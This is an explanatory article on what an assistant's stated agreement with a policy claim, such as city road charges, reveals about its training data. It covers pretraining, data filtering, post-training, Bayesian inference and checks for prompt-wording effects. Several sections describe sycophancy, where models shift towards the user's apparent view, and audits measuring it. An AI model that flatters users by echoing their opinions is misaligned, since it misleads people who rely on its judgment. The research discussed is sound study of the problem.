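# What a language model's stated agreement reveals about its training data

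## How a language model comes to state an opinion

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their developers first fit a model to a large collection of text, then train it further to answer questions. If a user asks an assistant whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre, it may reply "I agree", lay out both sides or decline to choose. A response's stance on a claim is whether it supports the claim, opposes it or is neutral.

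A language model's "opinion" is best taken to mean only the stance it expresses. Counting its answers does not settle whether a belief lies behind that stance. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) warn that attributing beliefs to a model may be fraught. They are more willing to attribute beliefs to "the Assistant", the character whose lines the model produces, much as a reader attributes beliefs to someone in a novel.

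### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred draws. The words "I agree" are generated by the same procedure as the rest of the reply.

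The probabilities come first from pretraining, the largest stage of training. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a real document, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. This stage produces a base model.

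Take an invented example. A training collection contains 100 texts that begin "Charging drivers to enter the city centre is", and 60 of them go on to support the policy while 40 oppose it. If the model gives probability *q* to a supportive ending, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

The penalty is about 0.98 at *q* = 0.9 and 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.673 at *q* = 0.6. A well-fitted base model therefore gives roughly 60:40 odds in that context, since always choosing the more likely side would increase the penalty.

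Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. If the total probability the model gives that group differs from the group's share of the training text, scaling the group's probabilities up or down would lower the penalty. Training should therefore close the gap in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. Because the result concerns totals over large groups of text, it does not guarantee the right probability for each claim.

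Experiments with planted contradictions come fairly close to the simple picture. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on the size of the model. Part of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and short strings get more probability. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicting facts. After fine-tuning, the older model GPT-2 XL gave the two versions of a fact average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, with the remainder going to neither.

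A model also learns patterns that run across documents, so a continuation that fits a pattern can be more likely than its frequency in the training data would suggest. When Krestnikov replaced the consistent false rule with random errors, keeping right and wrong solutions equally common, the largest model in that comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a 59% share. The correct solution also got 55.6% against one of the consistent false rules, for reasons the experiments did not identify. Most policy disputes, unlike mathematical problems, have no right answer, so it is unclear how much this effect would change a model's answers about road charges.

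### The same claim in different contexts

The 60:40 odds are for one opening phrase, averaged over every kind of text it appears in. Suppose that 30 of the 100 invented texts are newspaper editorials, 24 of them in favour, and the other 70 are forum posts, 36 of them in favour. The total in favour is still 60. A well-fitted model would give support a probability of 80% after a headline and a byline, and about 51% after a username and a string of earlier replies. A model that used 60% in both cases would predict both kinds of text less accurately.

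In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) showed that a web address alone can change a model's output. They prompted models with only the address of the English Wikipedia, sampled 4,096 passages and scored them with an automatic detector of abusive language. The address lowered the scores even for a model with ordinary pretraining, and lowered them further for a model that had seen web addresses in front of its training documents. But on tests of knowledge and common sense, invented addresses suited to each test hardly helped the ordinary model, raising its average score from 55.7 to 55.8. A source label can therefore change the manner of a model's output considerably while barely changing its test scores, so its effect on any particular opinion needs to be measured.

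A language model predicts an assistant's reply the same way it predicts any other text. Developers can make a crude assistant from a base model, without further training, by formatting the input as a dialogue and having the model complete the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant behaved helpfully. The model then predicts what a character like that would write next. The training data may contain no document in which an assistant discusses road charges. The model's probabilities must then come from related material, such as patient experts answering strangers or chatbots talking in fiction, rather than from a single frequency in the data.

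### From base model to assistant

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts with the responses they want, then train the model on these examples with the same kind of penalty as before. If the example responses on disputed policies mostly weigh both sides, the model will weigh both sides on road charges too, whichever side most of the editorials took.

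Fine-tuning can change the opinions a model states even when the examples were not chosen with politics in mind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular collections designed to teach a model to follow instructions. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot, and 72.3% of the relevant responses sampled from it were neutral. Alpaca contains machine-generated tasks and answers, and 67% of its sampled responses were supportive. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became much more neutral after training on WildChat, with most of the change in the first tenth of the run. When trained on Alpaca instead, it became more supportive, and its neutrality barely changed.

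Preference optimization comes next. People or models compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Some methods use a reward model that imitates the judges' scores. This stage could turn a balanced answer on road charges into "I agree" if judges liked decisive answers or favoured the policy. But Bhatia and colleagues found that two standard preference datasets left stances close to where fine-tuning had put them, because the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in style. When they built pairs of responses that took opposite sides, a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO) strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved it only part of the way towards the contrary one. Another method, which ties the model more closely to its starting version, changed its stances little.

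Two more influences act after training. The first is the system prompt, which the company running the assistant can place before the conversation. It might instruct the model to avoid taking sides on public policy, or to speak for a cyclists' association. The user often cannot see it. The model continues from it as it does from other text, such as the Wikipedia address, but post-training has also taught the model to follow instructions in that position. The second influence is the user's message. "Isn't it time drivers finally paid?" invites agreement in a way that "Should cities charge drivers?" does not. The tendency to shift towards what the user seems to believe is called sycophancy. It can start in pretraining, since people often reply to others who share their views, and judges who enjoy being agreed with can strengthen it.

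### Training text, the web and public opinion

Even a pure base model's probabilities would reflect its training text, which is very different from a copy of the web. Most makers of leading models keep their training recipes secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published one in full, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it step by step.

The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Filters for spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetitive text and languages other than English cut this to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then sorted the remaining documents by quality within 24 topics. Its examples of good text included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from the forum site Reddit, so "quality" partly meant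 resemblance to a helpful answer. The team's example sampling scheme drops the lowest-rated 40% of a topic's pages and includes the top 5% seven times. The team also raised the share of science and software.

None of these steps is meant to change the balance of opinion, but each can. Another invented example starts with 100 web pages on road charges, 31 of which are copies of one supportive news article.

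| Step | Support | Oppose | Share in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on the web | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After removing copies | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| After dropping the 28 lowest-rated pages (8 support, 20 oppose) | 22 | 20 | 52% |
| After using 3 top-rated supportive pages seven times each | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The share fell by 17 points and then rose by 24 because of routine data preparation, not because anyone in the example changed their mind. The share that matters for the model is in the last row, which weights the text by how often training used it.

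The web is a poor sample of the public. Someone who posts about traffic every day contributes hundreds of texts, while most residents of the same city contribute none. Journalists, campaigners and officials are overrepresented because they write for a living. A filter that keeps only English text removes most of what people in Milan or Stockholm have written about the congestion charges they pay. Opinions also change after the crawl ends. A pollster would correct for who responded and who didn't, but a web crawl lacks the information needed to do this.

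Other models wrote some of the text. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained their model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, about 57% of which came from sources they label synthetic, mostly model-written. Much of this synthetic text is mathematics and code and has little to do with policy. It also includes question-and-answer material derived from Reddit and sets of instructions with model responses, so the "base" model has already been trained on some assistant-style text before post-training begins. An older chatbot's stance can enter the model through this material, as it can through WildChat during fine-tuning. Post-training text is selected separately, and its political balance can differ from that of the pretraining text, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*

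### An answer, its probability and a default stance

A single question to an assistant about road charges gets one sampled answer. A supportive answer from a model with a 60% chance of giving one looks the same as a supportive answer from a model with a 95% chance. Many programs also have a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program samples each token. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. A model with a 60% chance of giving the one-word answer "agree" then gives it every time, and repeating the question doesn't reveal that other answers had a 40% chance.

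The probability of an answer is harder to calculate, because one stance can be worded in many ways. Suppose the 60 supportive texts in the first example use six different sentences, ten texts each, while all 40 opponents write "a tax on the poor". The most likely single sentence is then hostile, although support is the more likely stance. Finding the probability of a stance therefore requires adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that express it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated such probabilities by drawing 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, mostly using a second model. With 50 draws, the estimate of a true 60% has a standard error of about seven points. When base models answered directly, the leading answer's share of the draws was a good guide to its accuracy. For example, leading answers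 with 70% of the draws were right about 70% of the time. In one family of models that they followed through training, supervised fine-tuning preserved this property fairly well, but DPO damaged it. GPT-4 (2023) had shown the same kind of loss on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning, in results that Kalai and colleagues reprint.

These tests used trivia and mathematics questions, which have correct answers to score against. They give some reason to treat a base model's 60% as evidence about its training text in that context. That reason is much weaker after preference optimization. An assistant that supports road charges in 95 out of 100 samples may do so because this training rewards the favoured response and does not reward matching the frequencies in the text.

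A default stance is broader still. It is the stance a model takes across many neutral wordings, with no system prompt and no hint of the user's view. To estimate it, Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, combined every version with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. They converted the resulting 2,160 answers per statement into scores from −1 for steady opposition to 1 for steady support. A score near zero can mean that the model's answers were mixed under every wording, or that they were consistently yes to some wordings and no to others. Even a clear score only describes how the model responds when asked directly to judge a statement. The same model can score near zero on road charges and still write a fierce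 editorial in favour of them when asked.

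## What agreement could show about the training data

Suppose an assistant replies "I agree" to the question about road charges. A reader who concludes that it "got that from its training data" could mean any of five things about the pretraining text:

1. Some of the text supports road charges.
2. Most of the texts that take a side support them.
3. The model's rate of agreement equals that share, so if 60% of those texts are in favour, it agrees 60% of the time.
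4. The answer points to this collection of text and not to another.
5. The text caused the answer, and different text would have produced a different one.

The claims are listed roughly from weak to strong, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, a few thousand forceful articles might cause a model to agree even if most texts in the training data disagreed.

### Finding a view and finding support for it

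A view occurs in the training data if at least one text supports it. A collection of billions of web pages almost certainly contains such a text for each side of a public dispute, so the model's agreement adds almost no evidence. Agreement with an obscure claim doesn't prove that the claim occurs in the data either, because a model can agree with a sentence that nobody has ever written.

Better evidence comes from searching the training data or, if it is secret, from getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) accept such reproduction as sound evidence in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, because a model that had never trained on the passage would have a negligible chance of producing it. This reasoning does not apply to the words "I agree", which are so short and common that a model could easily produce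 them without having trained on any particular passage.

A search for texts that express a view can also return texts that mention the view in order to reject it. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out that calling a vaccine dangerous is different from criticizing someone who calls it dangerous. They compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies that rebutted them, and found that the longest run of text a reply shared with its target averaged 3.44 words. Online writers often leave out the quotation marks around borrowed words. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mistook mention for use in 23% of the replies to misinformation.

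In an invented collection, 100 texts contain the phrase "road charges punish the poor". Forty of them assert it, 35 quote it to rebut it, and 25 report it without taking a side. A phrase search returns all 100, and they all look like support. The corpus balance, which is the share of supporting texts among those that take a side, is 40 out of 75, or 53%. Ceron and colleagues accounted for this by having their classifier record separately whether a document discusses an issue and whether it takes a position on it.

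Text that mentions a claim without endorsing it still affects a model. Training on "it is a myth that road charges punish the poor" makes "road charges punish the poor" more likely after "it is a myth that", but not necessarily in an answer to a direct question.

### Majorities and matching rates

To show that most training texts support a claim, someone has to classify the texts as for or against it and weight them by how often they appeared in training. To show that the model's agreement rate equals the weighted share of texts in support, they also have to measure the model's rate and compare the two figures across many claims with different levels of support, because one match could be luck.

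A model's stances can correlate with those in its training text without matching them. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the two, but a correlation can be high even when the levels differ. Suppose three policies have the support of 30%, 50% and 70% of the texts about them, and a model agrees with them 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The correlation is 1, yet the model usually agrees even with the policy that most texts oppose.

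A base model's probabilities may not match the proportions in its training text, even when that text is fully known. Krestnikov, who trained small models on contradictory solutions to mathematical problems, also paired each correct solution with four different wrong ones. The correct solutions made up 20% of the solutions but received 36.1% of the probability. Counting how often the model rates one solution as more likely than another also exaggerates a majority, much as sampling at temperature zero does. When one consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model rated the false solution as more likely than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When the rule supplied 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs.

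### Which text, and whether it was the cause

An answer can identify a particular collection only if other plausible collections would have made that answer less likely. Political opinions rarely meet this condition. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with five public text collections on 32 US Supreme Court cases. Six of the models correlated significantly with each of the Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR collections. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. Only two of the eight, both versions of OLMo, had trained on Dolma. A correlation with Dolma is therefore poor evidence that a model trained on it.

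Zhang and colleagues describe the same obstacle for a publisher who wants to prove that a company trained a model on its articles. The publisher has to know how often a model trained without the articles would behave the same way, and no outsider can retrain ChatGPT to find out. The publisher can get around this by adding a random nine-digit number to an article in advance, then ranking all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives them. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that it ranks in the top *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k*/*N*. For the top 1,000 of a billion, that is one in a million. A stance on road charges can't provide that kind of proof, because it has only three possible values and nobody assigned it at random.

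Showing that training text causes a model's answers requires comparing models that differ only in that text. *Where Knowledge Collides* did this on a small scale, with facts instead of opinions, by training two copies of the same model on biographies of 2,000 invented people. In one copy's training data, half of the people also had a second biography that contradicted the first, for instance about which university they attended. When asked about those people, the copy trained without contradictions settled on one answer, while the other became uncertain in its final layers. The contradictory biographies were the only planned difference between the copies, so they probably caused the uncertainty. Ceron and colleagues had no such comparison for political stances, and they describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

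### How far one answer should move the odds

Counting and retraining are expensive, and most people who wonder about a model's training text have only its answers. An answer can still be evidence about which side the majority of texts took. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio:

*LR* = P(model agrees | most texts support the claim) / P(model agrees | most texts oppose it).

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the answer equal the odds beforehand times *LR*. If the two possibilities looked equally likely at first, the probability that most texts support the claim becomes *LR*/(1 + *LR*).

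The table gives three illustrations with invented probabilities, all starting from even odds.

| What the user wrote | P(agrees), most texts support | P(agrees), most texts oppose | *LR* | Probability of majority support after "I agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral question | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| An endorsement of the claim, then the question | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| A rejection of the claim, then the question | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 |

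If a user has already endorsed road charges, a model's agreement is almost no evidence about its training data, because a sycophantic model would probably have agreed whatever its training text contained. If the user opposes road charges and the model still supports them, that is much stronger evidence, even though it happens less often. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the probability of the model's answer changes with the training text.

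With the same numbers, when the user has endorsed the claim, the model fails to agree with probability 0.05 if the claim has majority support and 0.15 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is one third, so a failure to agree lowers the probability of majority support from 0.5 to 0.25. When a conversation strongly favors one answer, the model's reply can therefore be informative, but only if it gives a different answer.

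The starting odds also matter. Someone with good reason to put the chance of majority support at 20% should raise it to 33% after the model agrees in response to a neutral question, which still leaves majority opposition twice as likely.

Estimating the two likelihoods is the hard part in practice. They describe how models in general respond when their text leans one way or the other, so estimating them takes a set of models with known training text and similar post-training, not one conversation with one model. If post-training made nearly every assistant favour road charges, both likelihoods might be 0.9. The ratio would then be 1, and the answer would carry no information about the pretraining text.

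### Thirty repeats of one question

If we ask the neutral question thirty times, we can multiply the ratios only if, once we know which way the training text leans, each answer is independent of the others. Thirty agreements would then give 2 to the power of 30, or odds of about a billion to one.

Thirty "I agree" answers aren't independent evidence about the training data if they all come from the same model responding to the same words. Suppose that 80% of models trained on mostly supportive text always agree with this wording, that 40% of those trained on mostly opposing text always agree with it, and that the rest never do. The first "I agree" doubles the odds that the model was trained on mostly supportive text. The other 29 add nothing, because any model that agrees once always agrees. Real models' answers vary more, and repeats do give a more precise estimate of how often a model agrees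 with one wording, but they can't show whether the agreement comes from the training text, the wording or post-training.

Survey statisticians use the design effect for a related problem, estimating the precision of an average when answers come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of models' cultural values, gives the design effect as 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per group and *ρ* measures how much more alike answers are within a group than across groups. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

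*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, applies this to its own 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With *ρ* at 0.171, the design effect is 5.15, so the responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide as first reported. If *ρ* were the same for the question about road charges, thirty repeats would be equivalent to about five independent answers, and a million would be equivalent to fewer than six, because the total can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

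Varying the wording helps more. Xu and colleagues also collected 30 answers per court case, but by sampling each of six wordings five times. At the same *ρ*, those would be worth up to 18 independent answers. Even that overstates their worth, because rewordings of one question share its topic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make models misbehave more widely, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit. That rule reduced one set of 195 prompt labels to 75 units.

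A hundred questions on different topics, all put to one assistant, still test only one pretraining run and one round of post-training. The answers can show that the assistant leans a certain way, but they can't show that the lean comes from the training text, because a post-training team with firm views could produce the same lean across all hundred.

### Meta's explanation of political lean

Meta made this kind of inference in April 2025. *The Llama 4 herd*, its announcement of a new family of models, says that all leading language models have historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributes this to "the types of training data available on the internet."

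Meta's claim is about cause, and it covers every leading model, including its own. Meta also assumes that the online text used in training leans left. It does not suggest that models agree at the same rate as the text, or that their answers identify any particular collection of text. The announcement includes no count of the texts and no experiment.

Meta reports that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 on a set of contentious topics. This drop can't be attributed to the pretraining data alone, because Meta changed both stages of training between the two models. It more than doubled the pretraining mixture, to over 30 trillion tokens, and used a new sequence of post-training steps. Both models learned from the internet, so the drop must have come from a different selection of text, from post-training or from something else that changed.

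"The internet" is also an incomplete description of what Llama 4 learned from. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that tracks what AI developers disclose, lists licensed data and people's interactions with the Meta AI assistant as well as publicly available text. During pretraining, Meta trained Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, partly to match the predictions of a larger model, Behemoth. Any lean in Behemoth could have passed to Maverick that way, although Behemoth may have learned it from web text.

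Meta's premise about the text has some support. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every pretraining collection they examined. But the imbalance was even larger in the post-training data they examined, so post-training could instead explain why models express left-leaning views.

Meta could start by testing its base models. If the lean appeared only after post-training, that would count against Meta's explanation. A stronger test would train small models on two versions of the pretraining text, one unchanged and one with equal support for both sides on selected topics, and then give all the models the same post-training. If Meta is right, the models trained on the balanced text should show less of a lean on those topics. Repeating the experiment with a second post-training recipe would show how much of the lean comes from each stage. A clear result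 would apply only to Meta's recipe, so other developers would have to run the same test before anyone could say that internet text explains the lean of all leading models.

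## Checking that the answer does not depend on the wording

Before tracing a model's stance to its training data, a researcher has to show that the model has a stance. Suppose an assistant agrees that cities should charge drivers to enter, and in a fresh conversation also agrees that cities should let drivers in for free. The assistant is agreeing out of habit, and the training text on road charges may have had nothing to do with its answers. To check for this, the researcher can phrase the claim in many ways, some that should get the same answer and some that should get the opposite one, and compare the results.

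| What to vary | What this controls for | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples at temperature 1 | Luck in drawing tokens | One prompt gets both answers |
| Paraphrase | Choice of words | The stance changes though the meaning doesn't |
| Negation or reversed meaning | A tendency to agree | The model supports a claim and its opposite |
| Order of the answer options | A preference for a place in the list | The choice follows the position |
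| Labels of the options | A preference for a letter or word, such as "A" or "no" | The choice follows the label |
| Forced choice and free text | Pressure to pick a side | The chosen option contradicts the written reply |
| Categories for neutral answers and refusals | Non-answers that pass for a stance | The score rests on a small share of the answers |

### From one statement to 2,160 answers

The 2,160 answers per statement that Ceron and colleagues collected in 2025 follow a protocol from an earlier study, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024). It has four steps:

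1. Collect the statements. The 239 in the set come from voting-advice questionnaires for parliamentary elections in seven European countries between 2021 and 2023. One from Germany reads "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily."
2. Rewrite each one. Three paraphrases keep the meaning. A negation adds "not". A reversal turns the meaning round without "not", usually by replacing the main verb. With the original, that makes six versions.
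3. Write the instructions. Three address the model personally, for example by asking whether it agrees or disagrees, and three set an impersonal task, such as classifying the statement as "beneficial" or "harmful". Each appears with its two labels in both orders, which makes twelve.
4. Test the 30 answers to each prompt. A bootstrap (redrawing the sample 1,000 times from the answers themselves) gives a 95% interval for the share in favour. The prompt passes if the interval excludes both 45% and 55%. The paraphrases and the swapped labels must then produce the same stance as the original, and the negation and the reversal must produce the opposite one.

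The 2024 study gave this test to chat models of the time, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and gave 50 of the statements, with their variants, to six students. It measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when answers tend to be opposites. On paraphrases, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.89 and the students 0.90. On negations, where the ideal score is −1, the students scored −0.69 and the model only −0.36. Testing only paraphrases would have made the model look about as consistent as the students.

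The students didn't always reverse their answers either, but a failed reversal doesn't necessarily mean a contradiction. For example, someone who likes the current air tax can reject both a higher one and a lower one.

The last step is strict, since with thirty usable answers a prompt passes only if about 22 fall on the same side. This works for finding clear-cut stances but is awkward for studying training text, because a model that faithfully reproduced a 60:40 split would fail about nine times in ten. The 2025 reuse avoids this problem by scoring each statement instead of passing or failing it. Base models failed the 2024 tests altogether, and Ceron and colleagues took this as a sign that direct questions are a poor way to examine models not trained to answer them.

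### Yes to a claim and yes to its negation

A tendency to agree looks the same as support until the claim is reversed. Three invented models illustrate this with the statement on air traffic. One consistently supports the tax, one always picks the agreeing label, and one answers at random. Each answer scores +1 if it favours the tax and −1 if it opposes it.

| Version (number of answers) | Consistent supporter | Always agrees | Random |
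|---|---|---|---|
| Original (360) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Negation (360) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Average of these two* | *1* | *0* | *0* |
| Three paraphrases (1,080) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversal (360) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *Average of all 2,160 answers* | *1* | *0.33* | *0* |

The model that always agrees scores zero, as it should, when tested on only the claim and its negation. It scores 0.33 over all six versions if every answer counts equally, because four versions state the claim and only two state the opposite. Giving the two directions equal weight brings the score back to zero. The final score still doesn't distinguish this model from the random one, so a careful report also gives the results for each direction.

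Two shares are enough for a rough version of the check. Let *y* be the share of "yes" answers to a claim and *n* the share of "yes" answers to its opposite. Then

support = (*y* + 1 − *n*)/2, and yes-bias = *y* + *n* − 1.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses the second formula. Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time when asked whether cities should charge drivers, and 70% of the time when asked whether they should let drivers in free. Its support for charging drivers is 60%, and its yes-bias is 0.6. Measured with the first question alone, its support would be 90%.

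*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* points out that averaging removes the bias only if both agreement rates can shift by the full amount of the bias. Suppose that an unbiased model would agree with a claim 80% of the time and with its opposite 20% of the time, and that a yes-bias adds 30 points to each rate. The first rate can't rise above 100%, so the formula gives (1 + 1 − 0.5)/2, or 75%, instead of the true 80%.

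When a questionnaire has more claims from one side than the other, a model that tends to agree will appear to favour that side. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded the 62 propositions of the Political Compass test, a popular online quiz, and found that 36 lean right and 20 lean left. Agreeing with everything therefore moves the score to the right. On the European statements, the effect is reversed. When Ceron and colleagues simulated a model that always agrees, it matched left-wing and centre parties more often than right-wing ones.

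Neither study's main result depends on the models' tendency to agree with statements. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested scored left of centre on the Political Compass, although this tendency would have pushed them to the right. Ceron and colleagues analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models sided most with left-wing parties in both analyses.

### Pulls towards a letter, a word or a place in the list

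*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is the standard older evidence on labels and order. It took 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey and recorded the probabilities that 43 models gave to the answer letters. Every model favoured whichever answer was labelled A, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer almost always chose it. Averaged over different answer orders, the base models' probabilities were close to even on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

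Earlier researchers had compared models' survey answers with those of demographic groups and suggested that the groups with the closest answers might be better represented in the training text. But a model that splits its answers evenly will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on both opinion surveys and the census questions. Instruction-tuned models departed further from an even split, but even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to the census, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

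People in surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the same tendency in five models, using legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun compared a neutral question ("valid" or "void"?) with yes/no versions, and concluded that in English the models lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

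The English counts can also be read as a shift away from the option the question named, more than a shift towards "no", whether the question asked about agreement or disagreement. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" meant choosing "valid". GPT-4o answered "no" to questions of this kind 1,476 times, but chose the equivalent option 2,129 times in the neutral version. The counts for the other four models also fell. Part of the shift may come from the baseline, since the neutral question always listed the named option first.

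Separating such causes requires varying them independently. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 1.35 million answers to moral dilemmas from ten frontier models. Huang asked both whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed it, put "yes" before "no" in some prompts and after it in others, and in further runs replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang measured the strength of each cause's effect as a number between −1 and 1.

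With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" both when asked if it approved and when asked if it opposed, a total bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the answer words themselves and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a total bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A yes/no question can hide this because answering "yes" is also affirming, so a bias against the word can offset a bias towards affirming. More reasoning changed the mix of biases but did not remove them.

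Newer models still show such habits, though in a milder form on average. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. The models leaned towards "no" on plain yes/no questions in every combination of model and language. The average lean created a gap of 22 percentage points between asking whether an act was wrong and asking whether it was right. When the models chose between two written-out statements, they slightly preferred the one listed second and the one that repeated the question's term.

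No single correction will fit every model or task. On logic problems, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some current models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". It pairs each item with its negation so that a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

### Forced choices and free text

Many tests tell the model that it must pick an option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) left out that instruction and gave ten models of the time the 62 Political Compass propositions with four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one 76% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not have opinions,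 in 63 it argued both sides, and in only six did it refuse outright.

Some models answered more often when prompts added pressure, for example with "or I will lose my job". Under such prompts, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least four in five propositions, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. Some answers also changed with the wording. When Röttger and colleagues worded the opening of the question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B to 14.

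When asked to write something that takes a clear stance on each proposition, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23. Every switch went from agreeing on the form to disagreeing in the text. If the models had just been unstable, some switches should have gone the other way. The one-way pattern suggests a tendency tied to the format, either to agree on forms or to disagree in essays.

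Researchers who use forced choice reply that it correctly identifies a model's general political leaning. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass by arguing that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this. Under all ten openings, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, although their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. A forced test may therefore show which way a model leans overall but be wrong about its position on a single issue, such as road charges.

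Even the direction of a measured bias can depend on the test's format. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of bias to ten frontier models. The models tended to favour women in tests that forced a decision, such as choosing between job candidates, but showed male stereotypes in tests of what they wrote unprompted. These tests also differ in content, so format may not be the whole explanation.

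Results are more encouraging when the content is held fixed. Huang had models rate the same courses of action under 24 combinations of scale and wording, and separately had them state a decision in free text, which another model then classified. The median correlation between the ratings and the decisions was 0.87. Huang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.92 between free sentences and choices among written-out statements. Both studies asked for a judgment each time, whereas Röttger and colleagues switched from a questionnaire to a writing task. Current models may give consistent judgments when asked for them and still write text that doesn't match those judgments.

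Negative questions such as "Do you not agree?" deserve particular suspicion. Huang and colleagues found that the opening "yes" or "no" contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31% of the replies they could compare, against 3% after a plain question. English speakers are also unsure what "yes" means in answer to a negative question. The rest of the sentence remained consistent with the models' other answers, so a researcher who scored only the first word would have wrongly reported that the models' position had changed.

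### Neutral answers and refusals

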